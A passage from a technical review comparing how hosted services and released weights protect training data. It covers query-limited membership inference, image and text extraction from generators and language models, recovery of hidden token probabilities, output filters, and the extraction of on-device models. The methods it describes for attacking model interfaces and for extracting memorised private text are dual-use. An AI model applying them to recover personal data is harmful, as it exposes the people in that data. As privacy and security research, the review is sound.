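They also tested an attack that never queries the service about the record in question. The attacker asks the service to label a collection of similar data, trains a local copy on those labels, and examines the copy instead. The number of queries depends on the size of the collection, and afterwards the attacker can check any number of people without contacting the service again.

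Both groups concluded that limiting queries would probably not be a suitable defence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues noted that an attacker can open several accounts. Neither group tested query limits on a live service, so they based their conclusion on the number of queries the attacks used.

Later attacks reduced the number of queries per record to one. In *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker does most of the computation on their own computer. For each record, the attacker trains 16 models with it and compares them with 16 trained without it. The attacker then looks for an altered version of the record that the first group labels correctly and the second group mislabels, and submits it to the real service once. The returned label shows which group the service's model resembles.

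In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) alter a record just enough that a model not trained on it would probably mislabel it. They use their own models to judge how much alteration this takes. If the service still returns the right label, the record was probably in its training data.

| Attack | Data | Queries per record | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choquette-Choo and colleagues | Texas | 10,000 | 80.3% of all records judged correctly |
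| Li and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 131 | Score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 81.65% of all records judged correctly |
| Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96.2% of the records it flagged were training records |

All four attacks reveal only whether a record was in the training data. Their results are not directly comparable because the models and measures differ. The 96.2% may apply to a small part of the training data, since Peng and colleagues required the attack to find only a little over 1% of the training records. On the same measure, earlier label-only attacks reached at most 71.4%, even with about 6,000 queries.

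In a more direct comparison on the same CIFAR-10 model, Wu and colleagues' single-query attack did as well as an older attack that used more than 20,000 queries (81.65% against 81.38%). It did worse on some other data, such as the shopping records, where it reached 68% to 70% and the older attack reached 74%. MemGuard had a negligible effect on the single-query attack.

If an attack needs only one query per person, a limit of 100 queries a day still lets the attacker check 100 people a day. Monitoring is unlikely to help much either, because a single query gives a provider much less to notice than an attack that sends thousands of altered versions of one record. Those versions make a recognisable pattern, and Wu and colleagues show that the scores in such an attack look quite different from those of normal use.

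Both one-query attacks, however, need data similar to the real training data, which may be hard to get for a rare disease, for example. The version by Wu and colleagues in the table also trains 16 new models for every person the attacker wants to check, though they offer a usually slightly less accurate version that avoids this. As with the earlier attacks, the models attacked were small and had trained on little data. Researchers have continued trying to reduce the number of queries, for example Li, Li and colleagues in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (2025).

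### How many pictures an image generator has to produce

Attackers can extract training images from image generators, but it can take a very large number of queries. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues selected the 350,000 most duplicated training images of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in total, and recovered 109 training images, or about one for every 1.6 million pictures. An account limited to 100 queries a day would take almost 4,800 years to generate all 175 million.

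This average greatly overstates how many pictures it takes to recover one particular image, because almost all of the 175 million pictures came from captions that yielded no training images. A generator normally produces a different picture each time, so the researchers' automatic search flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. A picture that appears ten times in 500 tries takes about 50 tries on average to appear once, which is half a day's allowance.

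A query limit would therefore have made searching for memorised images impractical, but would have done little to stop someone who already had the right caption. The researchers ran the model on their own computers, where no limit applied.

### Limiting a language model's interface

Liu and colleagues, whose guarantee in bits the previous section described, ran the most relevant recent test for language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and passages from BookSum, a collection of literary texts and summaries. They counted a passage as extractable if an ideal attacker would need at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) queries on average.

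By this measure, 20% of the passages could be extracted from the original model. The share fell to 0.4% in a version that other developers had trained further, first to follow instructions and then to avoid repeating its training data word for word. Adding limits on the interface reduced the share to 0.03%.

The interface limit was on how many token probabilities the service lists at each step, not on the number of queries. Liu and colleagues call this number m, and a provider can reduce it.

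In this calculation, m determines how well the attacker can tune the sampling settings. Suppose the correct next token ranks second and normally has a 5% chance of being sampled. If it is on the disclosed list, the calculation assumes that the attacker can find settings that raise its chance to 1/2. Otherwise, its chance stays at 5%. These chances multiply across a passage. If a passage has ten such tokens and the model is practically certain of all the others, the chance of generating it in one query is about one in 1,000 when the ten tokens are on the list and one in 10 trillion when they are not.

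The reduction from 0.4% to 0.03% is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues calculated both shares from the ranks and probabilities of the correct tokens, and no one has tested them by sending billions of queries. The calculation also assumes that hiding the probabilities stops attackers from tuning the settings. Many services let users change the settings without seeing any probabilities, so an attacker could try several settings or find good ones on a similar open model. For such a service, 0.03% may be an underestimate.

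At 100 queries a day, one account would need about 118,000 years to reach the threshold of 4.3 billion queries, while a million accounts would need 43 days. An ordinary user may therefore already be unable to extract many of the passages in the original 20%.

Liu and colleagues also tested extraction with fixed sampling settings, using about 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages from web pages and, again, Llama-3.1-8B. When the model could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the extractable share of passages levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 queries per passage. Under this setting, the model can never produce a whole passage if any token in it ranks below 40th.

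Restricting the model to its more likely tokens is harder to get around than a query limit, because extra accounts do not help. But an attacker who knows or guesses an excluded token can add it to the prompt and let the model continue from there. The restriction also makes the remaining tokens more likely, so it can make some passages easier to extract.

### Recovering token probabilities that a service hides

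A service that discloses only a few probabilities may still reveal the rest through another feature. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Some services showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to stop a chatbot from using a certain word. A user could raise an unlikely token into the top five, see its new probability, and calculate the original from the known size of the adjustment.

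Each query revealed about four new tokens. For a model with 100,000 possible tokens, recovering the full list for one prompt would take about 25,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues used such lists to steal part of a model, not its training data. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. This layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run it.

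The same weakness could help attackers extract training data. An attacker who wants to check a particular passage needs only the probability of the correct token at each position, not the full list of probabilities. This takes roughly one query per token, or 50 queries for a 50-token passage. An attacker with thousands of candidate phone numbers could use this method to find the one to which the model gives the highest probability, but the method does not reveal unknown text.

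Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. They did not withdraw token probabilities altogether. Liu and colleagues listed what several services offered as of April 2026:

| Service | Token probabilities disclosed | Can users change sampling settings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
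| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | Five most likely | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 20 most likely | Yes |
| Google Gemini | 20 most likely | Yes |

Providers have released newer models since then, and the settings may differ between them. The list shows that the same company can disclose different amounts for different models. Customers may also get different access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure than through OpenAI.

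Even when a service returns only text, users can estimate the model's probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, though for checking whether someone's model derives from another developer's rather than for extracting training data. Their test measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to text that the original model saw late in training.

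Such estimates take many queries when the token is unlikely. If a token has probability p, the typical relative error after n tries is

√((1 − p) / (n × p))

so an error of about 10% takes around 100 tries for a token with a 50% chance, but around 9,900 for one with a 1% chance. Hiding probabilities and limiting queries therefore work better together. Without a query limit, users can estimate the hidden probabilities, and if the service discloses them, users do not need the extra queries.

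### Output filters

An output filter lets users ask anything but blocks or changes answers that contain protected text. It can protect a passage that the model completes every time, which a query limit cannot do.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested a strict output filter in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023). Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a sequence of a certain length from the training data. If so, the model must generate a different token. This prevents all exact copies of that length, but the model often continued with almost the same text, changing only a word or some punctuation. A reader would still recognise the passage, and any personal information in it could remain intact.

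GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has an optional filter that, according to GitHub's documentation, compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub and hides the suggestion if they match. Ippolito and colleagues found that small changes to the style of the prompt could make Copilot produce near copies that the filter missed. GitHub has since added an option to show users where the matching code comes from instead of hiding the suggestion. This helps with licensing but does not keep the code secret. The filter compares suggestions only with public code, so it is not designed to catch a password from a private file.

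Liu and colleagues prove that making an exact passage sufficiently hard to extract also makes near copies less likely on average, if the model gives similar probabilities to similar passages both before and after the defence. This condition may be reasonable for further training, which can change the probabilities of many related passages together. It does not hold for an exact-match filter, which reduces the probability of one passage to zero and may leave a version that differs by one comma as likely as before.

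A filter can also leak information. If users can tell that it has blocked an answer, they learn that the answer matches something in the protected collection. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could use this to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data, even if the model had not memorised them. A provider can reduce this risk by making a blocked answer look like any other, or by leaving secrets out of the collection that the filter checks.

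Newer filters try to rewrite text instead of just blocking it. BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), searches an answer for long quotations from protected works and has a model rephrase them. It repeats this until no long quotation remains, and can refuse to answer if rephrasing fails. It can change a whole sentence, unlike a filter that replaces single tokens.

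A filter whose guarantee covers only quotations above a chosen length suits a publisher better than a person whose phone number is in the training data, because a phone number is much shorter than a typical quotation. If the provider lowered the threshold enough to catch the phone number, the filter would also flag many ordinary phrases. A filter that looks for anything resembling a phone number would catch it, but would also block the public numbers of shops and hospitals.

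## Experiments that compare holding the weights with querying a service

Keeping a model on a server protects its training data only if an attacker could learn more about that data with the weights than with queries. The most direct test is to attack the same model twice, once through a query interface and once with the weights, and compare the results. Few studies do this, and most of them test membership inference on small classifiers. Researchers who extract text from language models usually either run an open model on their own computers or query a commercial one whose weights they cannot get. Results from these two settings may therefore differ because of the model as well as the type of access.

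### Whether the weights help with membership inference

In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible membership inference attack needs only the model's loss on the record being tested. The loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. For a classifier it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so anyone who sees that probability can calculate the loss.

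The proof rests on an assumption about training, which is partly random, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with weights θ depends only on the total loss on the training records z₁ to zₙ:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−[loss(θ, z₁) + … + loss(θ, zₙ)] / T)

where a larger T means more random training. Adding a record z then affects this probability only through the loss on z. For an attacker who knows the other records, seeing θ multiplies the odds that z was in the training data by

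exp([τ(z) − loss(θ, z)] / T)

where τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z among models that did not train on it. Suppose T is 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and models that never saw the record give it 60% on average. The odds then rise by a factor of 0.99/0.60, or 1.65. An attacker can estimate the 60% by training similar models, and nothing else in the formula requires the weights of the model under attack.

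Even if the theorem held exactly, hosting could still help, because many services don't show the probability of the correct label. An attacker may also gain from having the weights even where they are unnecessary in theory. When Sablayrolles and colleagues attacked a very simple classifier, a method that used the weights was right 57.0% of the time, and one that compared every record's loss with the same threshold was right 54.4% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the optimal attack uses a different threshold for each record, and those thresholds are hard to estimate.

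Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption about training, which fits a special method where the developer adds designed noise and shrinks the training steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples and does not shrink its steps to zero. For stochastic gradient descent, Suri and colleagues derive a different formula for the best attack. Besides the loss, it uses the record's gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that record, and the curvature of the total loss around the final weights. The gradient and curvature together estimate how far the record would have moved the weights during training, and calculating them requires the weights.

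One of this derivation's own assumptions is that removing a single record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest value of the loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for large training sets, provided the record is not an outlier. But according to the long-tail theory of memorisation, outliers are the records that models most need to memorise, so the formula is least certain for the records at greatest privacy risk.

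They used the formula to build an attack that requires the weights, and compared it with LiRA, a strong black-box attack. LiRA trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group's losses on that record the real model's loss resembles. On a dataset of shopping records, the new attack ranked a random training record above a random outside record 70.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for LiRA. The gap was wider for confident identifications. When the threshold allowed one in 1,000 outside records to be wrongly flagged, the new attack found 7.5% of the training records and LiRA found about 1%.

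However, the new attack also requires access to every other training record. On a smaller version of the dataset, it scored 79.1% and a black-box attack with the same access scored 73.7%, which suggests that the weights help. But with access to only 90% of the other records, the new attack's score fell to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.3% that LiRA reached without this access. LiRA also did better on a larger network, and on a handwritten-digit task that Suri and colleagues had chosen because it was likely to fit their assumptions. Their attack therefore falls short of the optimum it approximates. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much better the best attack with weights is than the best one without.

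In an earlier experiment, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr compared the two kinds of access on five classifiers (*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, 2018). The attacker already knew half of the training records and used them to train a tool for recognising the rest. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Type of network | Queries only | Outputs of inner layers | Gradients |
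| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | Fully connected | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase (shopping) | Fully connected | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Seeing the network's internal values hardly helped the attack, but seeing gradients raised its accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain was much larger for the DenseNet than for the ResNet, although the gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones was about the same for both. The one-query guess from the previous section depends only on that gap, so the two models would have seemed about equally risky by that measure. Part of the gain may reflect how weak black-box attacks were at the time. LiRA, a later attack that does not use the weights, outperforms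 this one, according to Suri and colleagues.

The comparison in *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for judging hosting because it varies what the attacker knows about the training. The ImpMIA attack needs the weights and a pool of candidate records that includes at least part of the training set. The paper compares it with LiRA on the same models, trained on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs. The table shows the share of training records each attack found at a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 records from outside the training set.

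| What the attacker knows about the training | LiRA, with queries | ImpMIA, with weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The settings, the type of data and the share of candidates used | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| None of these | 2.3% | 5.3% |

LiRA works well only if its reference models resemble the real one, so it does worse when the attacker has to guess how the developer trained the real model. ImpMIA avoids this problem because it trains no reference models. Its apparent improvement in the second row may be due to the larger pool of candidates in that test. Outsiders rarely know how a company trained a private model, so withholding the weights may protect it more than standard tests suggest. Even without this knowledge, though, the two attacks were about equally good when averaged over all records. The weights mainly helped to identify a small number of records with near certainty.

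The 2019 theorem remains influential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives the fact that the two kinds of attack perform almost equally well as a reason to study only black-box ones. Studying only black-box attacks is reasonable for average accuracy, but Golbari and colleagues' results suggest it could understate the risk to individuals.

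For language models, withholding the weights does not prevent membership inference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that an attack using only generated text matched or outperformed the best attacks it classes as white-box. Niu, Ge and Huang tested another text-only attack on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026). On average, it found 42% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. This figure depends on how accurately the researchers identified the training texts, which outsiders usually have to infer.

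### Rebuilding training images from the weights

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) showed that the weights of a small classifier can be enough to rebuild specific training images the attacker has never seen. This goes further than the face reconstructions by Fredrikson and colleagues, which produced a likeness of a person rather than a specific photograph.

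The method relies on a theorem about certain networks that have trained until they classify every training example correctly. With further training, their weights approach a sum of contributions from individual examples:

θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

Here gᵢ depends only on the weights and the i-th example, and λᵢ is zero unless the example lies closest to the boundary between the two classes. An attacker who has θ can start with random images and keep adjusting them, along with the λ values, until the sum matches θ.

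Each weight provides one equation. Haim and colleagues' network for colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights and 500 training images, each with 3,072 colour values. That is 4.1 million equations for about 1.5 million unknown values, so there may be enough information to determine the images. With 50,000 training images there would be about 154 million unknown values, far more than the equations could determine, although images away from the boundary would not count towards that total.

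The researchers recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy images from a network that sorted photographs into animals and vehicles, and another that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The networks had trained for a million passes over the data, and reconstruction became harder as the number of training images grew. They produced about 100,000 candidate images per network and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training data. A real attacker could not make that comparison and would have to judge which candidates were genuine.

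This is a serious difficulty because false images can satisfy the equation equally well. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training image can often be replaced by two versions of it, shifted in opposite directions, without changing the sum. For two-layer networks whose training data does not vary in every direction, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge of what the data looks like.

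Attackers have such prior knowledge about photographs. They know roughly what a photograph looks like and the range of possible colour values, which Haim and colleagues used. The proof is more reassuring for data in which a false record looks as plausible as a real one, such as a table of blood test results. Haim and colleagues also found that longer training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes networks less vulnerable. This disagreement may arise because Refael and colleagues leave prior knowledge out of their theory.

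Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows the training procedure and every training record except one. The attacker adds an image to the known records, trains a model on them, and repeats this thousands of times with different images. They then train a separate network to infer the added image from a model's weights, and apply it to the real model's weights.

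Balle and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that uses the classifier's raw scores for 200 images of digits or 500 photographs instead of its weights. The table shows the average squared error per pixel, so lower numbers mean better reconstructions. Their baseline was the image closest to the missing one among those the attacker already had.

| Information available to the attacker | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
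| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Scores from queries | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Closest image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Weights, but not the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons that measure how much content an attacker recovers. Balle and colleagues call the black-box results only marginally worse, which is fair for the digits. For the photographs, the error was four times as large as with the weights, though still below the baseline. A limit of 100 queries a day would have delayed the black-box attacks by two days for the digits and five for the photographs. Withholding the scores might be a stronger defence, since this version of the attack depends on them.

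The last row shows how much the attack depends on knowing the starting weights, which are the values a network has before training. Developers usually choose them at random. When the attacker did not know them, reconstruction failed, even after Balle and colleagues increased the number of practice models for the digits to five million. But they point out that a company that fine-tunes a public model starts from weights anyone can download.

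Newer methods also use the model's starting weights. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the last layer's starting weights, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reconstructs data from the change in the weights during training. Releasing a model made by fine-tuning a public one on private records may therefore be riskier than releasing one trained from scratch, though the evidence comes from small networks.

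None of these methods comes close to recovering a large language model's training text directly from its weights. Golbari and colleagues report that attacks based on Haim and colleagues' approach work only with up to a few thousand training examples and mostly with simple networks. Balle and colleagues' photograph classifier had 55,000 weights, and the network that reconstructed its missing image had 226 million, about 4,000 times as many. At the same ratio, attacking a model with a billion weights would take a network with about four trillion weights and thousands of full training runs.

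Less detailed information about training data is easier to obtain. *WARP* (2026) uses the weights of two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, to estimate how much of their training data came from each of several domains. Such estimates could reveal a company's choice of sources, but they do not recover any individual record.

### Extracting text from open-weight language models

An attacker who has a language model's weights may be able to extract training text simply by running the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.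 Given only that book's first few words, the model could generate almost the whole text verbatim without any random sampling.

A survey like this takes far fewer runs with the weights, because a single run through the model gives the probability of a whole passage. Checking a novel made up of 2,000 passages of 50 tokens each takes 2,000 runs. A user who sees only text would need about 4,600 queries to have a 99% chance of seeing a passage that the model generates once in 1,000 tries. Testing the whole novel this thoroughly would take 9.2 million queries, or about 250 years at 100 queries a day. Calculating probabilities this way mainly helps people who already have the text, such as a publisher looking for evidence of copying or an attacker with a list of candidate phone numbers.

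An attacker who holds the weights can also choose any decoding method. Greedy decoding can lose a memorised passage at a single wrong token. Beam search keeps several continuations and compares their total probabilities, so it can recover a passage in which a less likely token leads to a much more likely continuation. Many services let users adjust the randomness of the output but do not offer beam search.

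These advantages matter less for a text that the model reproduces very easily. If the model can complete a book from the first few words without random sampling, hiding the probabilities does not protect the book. The provider would have to rely on an output filter or on training the model to refuse such requests. Researchers have also extracted long passages of books from commercial services.

Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered a different kind of training data, the examples that developers use after initial training to teach a model to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or behave safely. Another model trained on the recovered examples achieved a meaningful part of the original's performance. This extraction mainly harms the developer, whose examples may be expensive to produce, though they could also contain private information.

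They looked for similarity in meaning as well as in wording, and estimate that approximate text matching would have found at most a tenth as much. Some of what they recovered is therefore not training-data extraction in the strict sense of reproducing text almost word for word. A mathematical problem can still be useful for training if its numbers are changed, but a phone number with different digits is wrong. They tested only open models, so their results do not show how much hosting would have helped.

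In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, existing methods extracted gigabytes of text from open models such as Pythia, but the researchers had to develop a new attack for ChatGPT, a hosted model. They attribute the difficulty to the training that makes ChatGPT behave like an assistant, not to the lack of weights. ChatGPT also differs from Pythia in training data and size, so the comparison can't show how much access to the weights alone would have helped.

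A better experiment would put an open model behind an ordinary commercial interface with query limits, hidden probabilities and an output filter. One team would attack the model through the interface, and another would attack it using the weights. Liu and colleagues' calculation for Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to this, but it was an estimate for an ideal attacker and covered only the limit on disclosed probabilities.

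Without such experiments, hosted models can also look safer than they are. Anyone can measure what an open model has memorised, but outsiders can test a hosted model only through its interface. If they find less memorised data in the hosted model, it may have memorised less, or they may have been unable to search as thoroughly.

### Other advantages of having the weights

Someone with the weights can also query the model without limit, as Carlini and colleagues did in their attack on Stable Diffusion. A group of computers generating 1,000 passages a second would reach Liu and colleagues' threshold of 4.3 billion queries in about 50 days. Many attackers could not afford this, but their budget, rather than the provider's rules, would limit them.

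Someone who holds the weights has several other advantages that follow from how hosting works and need no experiment to establish. A provider can log queries and suspend an account used to request the same private record repeatedly, but it cannot see what happens on someone else's computer. An output filter is normally a separate program, so a person running the model can leave it out. A service may also add its own instructions to every request, while someone with the weights controls the whole input.

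An attacker who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model without the provider's approval. This weakens safeguards that depend on further training, such as the one that made Liu and colleagues' literary passages much harder to extract. The original weights of that model are also public, so an attacker can avoid the safeguard by using them instead. If a developer releases only the safer version, an attacker can try to reverse the added training, since teaching a model not to produce a passage does not necessarily remove the passage from its weights. How much text this would make extractable again has to be tested.

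Releasing a model's weights is practically irreversible, unlike offering the model as a service. After Carlini and colleagues reported a weakness in commercial interfaces, OpenAI and Google could change them for every user at once. A provider that discovers a memorised medical record can block it while training a replacement model, then delete the old model. A developer who has published the weights can release a corrected version, but has no technical way to remove copies that people have already downloaded.

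If a developer retrains a model to remove one person's data, anyone with both versions may be able to learn about that data by comparing them. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr gave their attack a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and it distinguished the original training records from the added ones with 58% to 64% accuracy. This is a weak signal, and they tested adding records, not removing them.

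A released model also remains exposed to attacks that researchers have not yet invented. In 2026, researchers reported extracting email addresses from GPT-J-6B, which came out in 2021. A hosted model can also leak under a new attack, but only while the provider keeps it running, and the provider can change its defences. Anyone deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider how long the training data will remain sensitive. A person's genetic data or medical history may still be sensitive decades later, unlike a password, which can be changed after a leak.

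## Field studies of models shipped to users' devices

A company that ships a model inside a phone app also distributes the model's weights, because the phone needs them to run the model. Anyone can download the app, and surveys of real apps show how easily people can extract the weights.

### How many apps leave their models unprotected

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps for *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They took 12,711 that were listed as new or trending on Google Play, and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software unpacked each app and searched for machine learning libraries and files that looked like models. It identified 1,468 apps, about 3%, that ran machine learning on the phone.

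To find out which models were encrypted, the software measured how random each file was. Encrypted data looks almost perfectly random, with close to 8 bits of entropy per byte, while unencrypted model files typically had between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) did not protect their models at all, so an attacker only had to unpack the app and copy the file.

The 41% figure mostly reflects Chinese apps, because 1,131 of the 1,468 apps came from the Chinese app store 360 Mobile Assistant. In that store, 66% of the apps encrypted their models, compared with 26% on Google Play.

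For *SoK*, a review of ways to extract models from devices, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same software on about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, of which some 3,000 were distinct, since many apps use the same ones. Overall, 48.81% of the models were unencrypted, or 33.83% counting each distinct model once. Because these are shares of models rather than apps, they can't be compared with the earlier survey's figures to tell whether protection has improved. Within their own collection, however, they found that the unprotected share had risen over four years.

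Phone makers also leave some weights readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's own software and found readable weights in 368 of them, with no sign of encryption or obfuscation. On a test iPhone, changing 16 bytes in one weight file altered the model's predictions, which confirms that the phone used the weights in that file.

An attacker who can read a model file may still be unable to use some methods immediately, because developers usually convert models to a compact format that can make predictions but cannot calculate gradients, which several of the attacks in the previous section need. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attacker could reverse this conversion. The researchers searched 173,905 Google Play apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common phone format.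 Existing tools converted only 16 of these to a form that allows gradients. The researchers' own tool, which replaces or removes the operations that cause the other tools to fail, converted 226 (92.6%).

For most models, the outputs before and after conversion differed by less than 0.1% of their range. In tests on nine models, the converted copies helped the researchers produce doctored images that fooled the originals 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for an earlier method. The researchers did not try to recover training data, which may require a more exact copy. Phone models often store weights rounded to 8 bits, and conversion cannot restore the lost precision, which might hinder Haim and colleagues' method of rebuilding training images.

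### Encryption and obfuscation

Encrypting a model file stops someone from simply copying it out of the app. But the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and an attacker who owns the phone can then read it from memory. Sun and colleagues did this with a widely available tool for inspecting running apps, usually copying the model just before the app released the memory that held it.

The researchers tried 82 apps, managed to activate the machine learning feature in 29, and recovered models from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66%, a figure that *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and 18 out of 82 is only 22%. In many of the other apps, the researchers did not get to test the encryption, for example because an app required a local bank account. However, developers often buy the same model from a supplier, so the recovered models and their protection also appeared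 in 347 apps. One developer had encrypted each model and then encrypted the bundle containing them, but the researchers still found the decrypted models in memory.

When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models, they recovered none in a complete and useful form. Some apps would not run with the tool, and others required a foreign phone number or did not activate the model. The tool also has trouble recognising where a model begins and ends in memory, especially with newer formats. These failures show that the attack can take a lot of manual work, but not that the encryption would withstand a determined attacker. Encryption is therefore better at preventing mass collection of models than at protecting one valuable model. Decryption is also fast, taking 0.02 seconds for a 1 MB file on a Pixel 6 phone.

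Automated tools may reduce the manual work. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that adds a hidden mark to a model so that its owner can later prove theft. The tool must first rebuild the model in an editable form, and it succeeded with 81.14% of 403 Google Play apps. Unknown decryption methods caused some of the failures.

Obfuscation disguises a model, for example by renaming its parts, adding unnecessary layers or turning the whole model into program code. This makes the model harder to recognise and analyse, but it must still give the same answers. In *SoK*, a review of security for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identify this as the basic limit of obfuscation, because the information needed to compute the right answer has to come together when the model runs. One method they describe, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attack recovered from 98.76% to 52.52%,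 but used 28.1% more memory. Researchers are also building tools, including NeuroDeX, to reverse the conversion into program code.

Hiding half the weights may hinder a competitor who wants to adapt the model. It protects training data less, because many extraction and membership attacks need only the model's outputs, and an obfuscated model still produces those without limit.

### Secure enclaves

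An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a device's hardware that other software, including the operating system, should not be able to read. If the app decrypts and runs the model only inside the enclave, copying ordinary memory no longer reveals the weights. The device's owner can still send the model inputs and read its answers, so a perfect enclave reduces white-box access to black-box access. An enclave does not by itself limit the number of queries.

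Enclaves often have little memory and cannot easily use the graphics processor that makes models fast. Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured the slowdown in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), using three image classifiers on a desktop computer. The classifiers processed between 1.6 and 7.7 images a second when run entirely inside an enclave, compared with between 103 and 495 on the graphics processor without protection.

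Developers of enclave systems have tried to avoid this slowdown by shielding only part of the model. Zhang and colleagues attacked five such schemes, using three classifiers and four public image collections. Their attacker copies the exposed weights and fills in the hidden ones from a public model like the one the developer started from. The attacker then trains this copy on a few of the real model's answers and uses the copy's confidence scores to guess whether a photograph was in the training data. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations of classifier and image collection, where 50% is chance.

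| What the enclave shields | Scheme | Accuracy of membership inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | 69.6% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 63.9% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 67.0% |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 62.3% |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 58.0% |
| Simple non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 69.8% |
| Small additions trained on the private data | TEESlice | 50.0% |
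| The whole model | Full shielding | 50.0% |

ShadowNet gave no measurable protection. The attacker recovered 95% of the exposed weights, which ShadowNet had disguised, by comparing them with those of the public model. The other four schemes helped somewhat, but fine-tuning on private data can change weights throughout a model, so the part that each scheme leaves exposed also carries information about that data.

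Zhang and colleagues' own scheme, TEESlice, separates the two before training. The developer leaves a public model unchanged and trains small additions on the private data. The additions run inside the enclave, while the graphics processor does most of the public model's work. The enclave must also hide the data it sends to the graphics processor, which it does by adding random numbers. If h is the data, r the random numbers and g a linear layer of the public model, then

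g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

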